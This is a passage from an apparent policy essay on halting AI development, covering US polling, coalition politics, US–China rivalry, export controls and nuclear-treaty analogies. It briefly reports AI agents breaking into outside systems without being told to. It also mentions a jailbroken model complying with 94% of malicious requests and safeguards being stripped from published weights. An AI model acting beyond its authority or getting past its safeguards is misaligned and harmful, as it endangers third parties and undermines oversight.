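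| Is it acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind? | Published September 2026, Americans | Split | Goddard |

Support seems to shrink as it becomes clearer that the United States could fall behind. Hardly anybody objects to "careful" development, and the Fox News question behind the 8 in 10 figure did not mention that care would mean losing the US lead. The Politico poll in Goddard's report did raise that possibility, and respondents were divided even though 63% of them saw a real chance that AI could destroy humanity. Some of the difference may come from the polls' dates and samples. But many people evidently think that AI might kill everyone and still hesitate to slow down if a rival might not, much like a developer who will stop only if the other one does.

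People also give answers that are hard to reconcile. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters of adults backed slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause, so more than a third must have backed both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or they may have agreed with anything that sounded cautious. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so the CBS finding that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it is a useful check on its figures.

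The 58% who oppose superintelligence do not necessarily support the Sanders and Casar bill. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which ran the poll, defined superintelligence to respondents as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. The bill's definition is much broader, and voters who oppose such AI might still object to losing a product they already use.

Democrats and Republicans differ less in how they see the danger of AI than in what they would do about it. Majorities of both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, think AI is moving too fast. But in June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. In May, Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reported that 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with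 other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted to act alone. Few policies would satisfy a Republican who wants to slow AI down, keep the American lead and avoid foreign commitments.

### An issue that decides few votes

Voters can hold these opinions without basing their votes on them. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026, AI came last of 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about. The organisation that commissioned the poll wants tighter AI rules, so it had no obvious reason to make the issue look unimportant. In July, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that voters' top issues were threats to democracy (28%), the economy (27%), immigration (16%) and healthcare (13%).

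About 8 in 10 adults tell pollsters that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. But they can say so without giving up anything else. A senator who ignores them on AI but agrees with them about the economy will probably keep their votes.

Jobs and data centres may matter more at elections because people can connect them to their own lives. In a March Quinnipiac University poll reported by ArcaMax, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Cappelletti cites another poll in which 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. This helps explain why Sanders began with data centres. It also means a politician can satisfy many worried voters by lowering electricity bills, without slowing AI.

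### The 2026 midterms

Four days before the midterm elections of 3 November, Mousicos suggested that fear of AI could influence who controlled Congress. Data centres became prominent in major races during the campaign, and several possible candidates for president in 2028 hurried to publish plans for AI. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, proposed new rules in September, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

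However, a change in either party's seats is very weak evidence of how many people want AI development to stop, because the elections were not a vote on a halt and both parties include supporters and opponents of one. In Labow's report, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, their reasons could include jobs, data centres or a dislike of Trump.

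Single races are also weak evidence. Before his new organisation commissioned the poll on the 13 issues, Alex Bores lost a race for Congress in New York in which the AI industry made him one of its main targets. The industry's spending may have caused his defeat, or voters may have preferred his opponents for other reasons.

The midterms also left the main legal obstacle, Trump's veto, in place. He remains president until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. On 23 November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted a congresswoman asking how many more engineers had to warn about AI before Congress regulated the industry.

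### Can unlike allies agree when to stop stopping?

Even if supporters of a halt won enough votes, they might disagree about when to end it. Somebody who fears loss of control would lift the halt once AI was reliably obedient. But an obedient superintelligence would replace workers more effectively than an unreliable one, so a trade unionist would have a reason to keep the halt. Obedience would be irrelevant to somebody who thinks it immoral to build a rival to human beings. The Sanders and Casar bill would make a ban permanent, but Scholz, who endorsed the bill, supports a ban "for the foreseeable future" and so may disagree about when it should end.

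The data-centre moratorium shows what happens when the allies combine their demands. It would end only after Congress passed laws to ensure all of the following:

- federal approval of AI products before release
- protection for workers and a share of the wealth for the public
- no increase in consumers' electricity bills
- no added harm to the climate or environment
- a local right to reject a data centre
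- no government subsidies
- union jobs with strong labour standards

If each of the seven demands independently had a 70% chance of becoming law, the chance of all seven passing would be about 8%. Congress would negotiate them as a package, so 8% is too low, but every group would still have a reason to hold out for its own demand. The environmental condition might be impossible to meet while data centres draw any power from gas or coal. The moratorium could easily become a ban that some of its supporters never wanted.

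The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill ends when a regulator has rules and a review process, so allies could support it without agreeing on which harm matters most. They would then argue about the rules, such as whether a model that put a million people out of work counted as safe. But before the halt began, Congress could at least settle who decides, as the biologists of 1974 did when they asked the NIH to set up a committee.

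Disagreements within a coalition may also be more likely to prolong a halt than to end it early. Most laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill. Suppose a halt passes with exactly 60 votes: 25 from senators worried about extinction, 20 from those worried about jobs and 15 from those worried about electricity bills. If electricity becomes cheap and the last 15 change sides, the 55 senators who want to repeal the halt are still five votes short, so it continues with only 45 supporters. If Congress had to renew the halt every year, those 45 votes would not be enough and it would lapse. Lawmakers who worry about a permanent halt should therefore prefer one that expires unless Congress renews it, while those who worry about ending the halt too soon should prefer one with no end date. A president could weaken either kind by declining to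 enforce it.

There is some evidence that such a coalition can win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after opposition from Democrats, Republican state officials and populists including Bannon. These opponents wanted different state laws, but they only had to agree to block the proposal. A ban on building superintelligence would require similar agreement, at least at first. A moratorium on data centres would require more, because the allies would have to agree on what may be built afterwards. They might do better to pass separate halts, so that the halt on construction could end once electricity bills were under control, while the halt on training could continue until there was evidence about safety.

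## Agreement between the United States and China

Opponents of an American halt most often object that China would keep developing AI, so the harm would still happen and the United States would lose power to China. A Chinese official could make the same objection to a Chinese halt, but nearly all the public evidence concerns an American one.

The argument about power is weaker for people who are sure of disaster. China would gain power from AI only if the AI mostly did what the Chinese government wanted. If nobody can control a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, China's leaders have as much reason to stop as anyone else.

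The objection also needs three factual claims:

1. China is close behind the United States.
2. China would not stop if the United States did, and would not agree to stop together.
3. China can keep advancing without American models and chips.

### How far behind is China?

China is indeed close behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, put the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the lead at four to eight months. The gap may be larger for unreleased models, since OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly hold some far stronger than their public ones, but Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Either way, a lead of several months would not protect anybody for long if China could keep up its present pace without American help.

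### Chips and copying

It is much more doubtful that China could do so. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing chips, and they struggle to make the specialized memory that AI chips need.

Chinese companies have therefore relied heavily on American chips, some of them obtained illegally. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models in South-East Asian data centres with chips they could not legally have imported. American law allowed this because it controlled the sale of chips but not their use from abroad.

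In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict that remote access. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip China can still buy under licence, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying China has ordered few of them. Bessent thinks China is trying to build its own chips and is "probably many years behind". If he is right, China is accepting slower progress now so that it can be independent later, and the third claim will become more accurate over time.

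Chinese companies also depend on American models for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, which gives them models close to the best at a fraction of the usual cost. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in stressing how much they copy. But even Anthropic says that talented researchers and gaps in the export controls also help explain why Chinese models come close.

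The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to reach today's American level after an American halt. If those estimates are right, China would advance at only one-third to two-thirds of its present pace without new American work to copy, though it would still reach that level eventually. Somebody who wants tighter controls because Chinese companies copy American work can't also argue that those companies would continue at full speed after a halt.

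This reasoning would weaken if Chinese companies' models, which can already help with AI research, became good enough to do most of the research themselves. The loss of American models to copy would then matter much less.

### Would China refuse to stop?

There is less evidence about this than either side tends to assume, because no American government has publicly offered China a joint halt.

The Chinese government's first reaction to the American slowdown proposals was hostile. When Amodei published his essay in September 2026, he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun added that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI and "serve no one's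 interests". Beijing was rejecting Amodei's framing, in which democracies coordinate first and then deal with China from a position of strength. Guo did not say whether China would accept a slowdown offered on equal terms.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, language plainly aimed at American export controls. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, and an action plan that gives the United Nations a central role. These proposals are mostly about sharing the technology and its benefits, and none includes a halt.

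Chinese companies' safety practices are not encouraging either. According to Anthropic, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that the companies would not stop by themselves, but weaker evidence about what the government would do, since it can order them to stop.

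In 2021 the Chinese government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which wiped out most of a very large industry within months. It already requires many AI services to pass a security assessment before the public can use them. A halt would therefore face fewer domestic obstacles in China than in the United States if Xi Jinping wanted one. Nobody outside his circle knows whether he does, but on the public record Trump is more reluctant than Xi. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a report on Xi's state visit to Washington, cites Xi as saying that AI must develop under human control and describes Trump as having repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

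### The incident hotline

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone".

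The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI. More importantly, nobody has publicly defined what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. This worry is realistic, because American AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026 without anyone telling them to. If a Chinese ministry had been the target, it would have had trouble believing that nobody ordered the break-in.

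Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This extends a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the meeting, Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

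The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, Bessent called American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China has publicly been warmer about the talks, calling them an "important pathway" in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), but it has not proposed a slowdown either.

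The channel could still be useful for a later halt. A rule to stop after "harm already observed" works between rivals only if both hear about the harm, and governments tend to hide their accidents. The Soviet Union admitted the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that obliges members to report such accidents to the countries they might affect. An AI agreement would need a similar duty to report and a list of incidents agreed in advance. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted the United States and China to go further and start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it did not expect a treaty.

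### Four strategies

People who take both AI's dangers and the Chinese rivalry seriously have proposed four main ways to deal with them.

| Strategy | Time it might gain | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Build up the American lead, then use it | 12 to 24 months | Controls on chips and copying work, nobody steals the models, and the leader is willing to give up its lead |
| Slow down alone | About a year | Chinese progress depends on American progress, and the United States can tell when China is about to overtake it |
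| Negotiate a joint slowdown | Years, perhaps decades | Both governments fear the danger and can check on each other |
| Threaten sabotage | As long as the threat is believed | Each side can spot a dangerous project in time and disable it without starting a war |

Some of these approaches can be combined. The AI Futures Project, for example, would have the United States slow down alone while negotiating. But a government that threatens to sabotage China's data centres will find it harder to get inspectors into them.

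### Building up the lead

Anthropic's paper *2028* recommends closing the gaps in export controls, punishing distillation and promoting American AI abroad. It cites a study in which stricter controls leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. In the paper's preferred scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028.

Anthropic argues that a large American lead over China would help with safety as well as power. It says that if Chinese companies are close behind, American ones will rush their releases and governments will be afraid to regulate. *Racing to the Precipice* supports the claim about rushing with a model in which the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, when all competitors can see each other's positions. Anthropic also expects China to negotiate more seriously about safety with a rival that is well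 ahead.

The main difficulty is that a lead makes AI safer only if whoever holds it gives it up by slowing down. The paper describes the lead as "breathing room" for democracies to set rules, but it does not commit Anthropic or anyone else to slow down once they have it. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, which is about as long as the whole lead in this scenario. The United States would therefore have to give up nearly all of its lead, which Trump has said he aims to keep.

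The United States could also lose its lead quickly. American AI companies are far from able to keep out a foreign government's spies, according to AI Futures Project, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built one. And racing ahead until 2028 is a poor plan if the most dangerous period comes before then.

### Slowing down alone

The AI Futures Project would begin with American rules, partly because they would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. It also thinks China might follow the American example, since China wants AI to be safe too, and that American regulators would gain experience they could use in a later agreement. If China did not go along, American companies would resume development before losing their lead.

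On the group's figures, the exchange is fairly favorable to the United States, which would give up a lead of four to eight months for a halt of about 12 months. That is one and a half to three months of halt for each month of lead. If American companies used the halt to protect their models from theft, they might afterward have a larger lead in the most capable systems than if they had raced.

The weakness of this strategy is that the United States would have to time its restart using rough estimates of how far unreleased Chinese models had come. If it planned to stop for 12 months but China needed only nine to catch up, American companies would restart three months behind. They would be further behind if Chinese models had begun to speed up China's research by then. A six-month halt would carry much less of this risk, but it would leave less time for safety work. The strategy therefore suits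 people who think a modest delay would help a lot, but it is not enough for those who think alignment will take a decade.

### A joint slowdown

They consider an agreement the only adequate plan. The MIRI treaty is the strictest version. The AI Futures Project published a milder one in July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which tells a story about how the next 14 years could go well. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says its "linchpin" is a system of AI regulation that the United States and China run jointly. In the story, the American government accepts this after a series of shocks convinces it that events are getting out of control. One such shock is the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws.

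Plan A would slow AI development rather than ban it permanently. AI would keep improving, and the economy would roughly double every year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the plan, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". All AI research would be public to make cheating harder. The group worries about hardware overhang if the agreement collapses, so it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a variation on nuclear deterrence that puts both sides' computing power at stake.

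An agreement could gain far more time than any American law, but both governments would have to be willing, and perhaps neither is now. They would also have to agree on the auditors, which would be much harder than it would be for Washington to appoint its own. If a crisis caught them unprepared, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while, because nobody would yet have a reliable way to check what the chips were doing. Publishing all research would also give the best methods to every country outside the agreement, a drawback that the group does not fully answer.

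China may also refuse because a freeze on AI at today's levels would keep it in second place. It has long declined to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons for a similar reason, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. China could more easily accept the same limit for both countries, but the United States would then have to let it catch up, which Trump has said he does not want.

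### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) propose a strategy that does not require an agreement. They argue that a great power would not let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. The threatened country would spy on the project, then sabotage it with cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. If every country expects this, they argue, none will try to build such an AI. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and recommend that governments make the threat clearer and keep data centres away from cities.

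This has the advantage of relying on self-interest. It is also consistent with Aguirre's fear that a country about to lose the race would attack first, but it treats that danger as a source of stability. Its stability would depend on how well each side can see what the other is doing. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate against an attack, which would be unmistakable. Here a government would have to attack first, based on spies' judgment that a particular training run was too dangerous.

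Such evidence will sometimes be wrong. If there is a 5% chance each year that one side wrongly concludes its rival is making a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A mistake would not always lead to an attack, or an attack to war, but any war would be between two countries with nuclear weapons.

Sabotage may also gain little time. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. If AI research speeds up enough for a project to become dangerous within weeks, spies might notice too late to act. Hendrycks himself was calling for an indefinite pause by November 2026. The threat of sabotage could still support such a pause by deterring both sides from breaking it.

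### Export controls and trust

The first two strategies work better if China cannot get American chips. But a joint slowdown requires China to believe that the United States wants safety and not just victory, so chip controls can undermine it.

Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the chip controls but thinks aggressively adversarial rhetoric about China does harm. The distinction is sensible, because a government can restrict chips without describing its rival as the great danger to the world. But milder rhetoric can only help so much, because Chinese officials can see what the controls do and already describe such measures as obstruction in their own proposals.

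Others doubt that the controls have worked. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Demis Hassabis, supported them in January 2023 because he thought they might keep China from building frontier AI. He later changed his mind and told The Wire China that they had failed. Chinese companies are only months behind, so the controls clearly did not do what he had hoped. Anthropic answers that China would have been level or ahead without the controls, and that they had too many gaps. Mallaby and Anthropic could both be right, and the tighter rules of November 2026 will be a better test.

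Export controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Inspectors can count nearly all advanced chips today because so few factories make them. If China builds a separate chip industry at home, it will be better able to continue AI development alone, and its compliance with a halt will be harder to verify. The controls therefore make it safer for the United States to halt alone in the next few years, but they make a joint halt more difficult after that.

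The best way to reduce the conflict is probably to include the export controls in the agreement. The United States could offer to relax them for chips in inspected data centres if China accepted limits on training, which would give China a reason to sign. This would work only if Chinese leaders believed the offer was real, and if American politicians who see the controls as a way to stay ahead permanently accepted losing them.

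### What nuclear treaties could count

The United States and the Soviet Union also distrusted each other, but they still limited their weapons. They began by agreeing to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. That August they signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The first limits on long-range missiles took another nine years.

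The 1972 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union worked without inspectors because it limited things that satellites could see. Each side counted the other's missile silos and submarines, and both promised not to hide them or interfere with the satellites. Neither could count warheads from space, so the agreement did not cover them, and both sides then put several warheads on each missile. An AI treaty that limits computing power has the same weakness, because it does not cover better training methods.

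In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They eliminated 2,692 missiles, and each country stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The same arrangement would suit chip factories. Treaties sometimes survived cheating. In 1983, American satellites found a radar station near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take the station down.

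Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes monitoring AI with the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments would declare their largest data centres, inspectors would visit them, and an agency would track chips as the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium. The United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they built. The blog post argues that monitoring AI would be easier than nuclear monitoring, because a gigawatt data centre is visible from space and advanced chips come from a few suppliers.

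That claim is right about the buildings, but a gigawatt can power about a million H100s. At the speed used earlier, they could perform 10²⁷ operations, twice the training compute of Grok 4, in 29 days. A site a tenth of that size could do the same in under ten months and would not count towards the limit. The proposal would also exempt existing data centres. Slowing the growth of computing power would be of some use, but neither country would have to stop training.

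The post also overstates the nuclear record by saying this system of inspections has held for more than 50 years. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built a bomb. The treaty's inspections apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. Separate treaties limited the two superpowers, and the last of these, New START, expired in February 2026.

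A single violation could matter far more under an AI treaty than under a nuclear one, and this is the biggest difference between them. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Had one side hidden 50 more, it would have gained about 3% and still been unable to survive a war, so inspectors did not have to find every warhead. A single hidden superintelligence might be decisive, so an AI treaty would need either much better inspections or a limit set well below the point of danger, which would leave time to discover a violation. Unlike warheads, models are files that people can copy, and chips have millions of ordinary customers, far more than enriched uranium does.

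One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties. That seems right for a complete halt. But a first agreement could be much more modest, like the 1963 test ban, and cover only the few training runs too large to hide.

### Other countries and published weights

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind anyone else. Anthropic describes China as the only other country with well-funded, highly talented companies close to the frontier, so the rest would need time to catch up, perhaps a couple of years by Scher and colleagues' estimate. That is enough time to negotiate with them, which the United States and China would still need to do.

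Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan matter more as suppliers than as rivals, because they make most of the advanced chips, the memory and the machines that produce them. If they joined the agreement, a country that stayed out could hardly build a large new cluster. But it could still use the chips it already had, and American and Chinese companies might move their work there, as Chinese companies did with data centres in South-East Asia.

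Countries behind in AI would want something in return for a halt. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for help with nuclear power. Continuations suggests letting countries that are behind in AI build more large data centres to serve their own people. This is fair and probably necessary, but these data centres could also train new models, so inspectors would have to visit them too.

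Published weights are harder to control. Once a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anyone can remove the model's safeguards and train it further. Several Chinese companies and some American ones release their weights. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese companies seemed to be keeping their best models private, but the weights of some leading Chinese models were still public that autumn.

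A halt cannot undo these releases. It can only limit how much better the best published model gets, and users would keep improving that model with cheap extra training and better software around it. If a company published its strongest model just before a halt began, a country two years behind would catch up in a day, at least while it had enough chips to run the model. Theft of the model could have the same effect. The United States and China would therefore have to agree on rules for publication and security before setting a date to stop training. Otherwise, announcing the date could set off a rush to publish.
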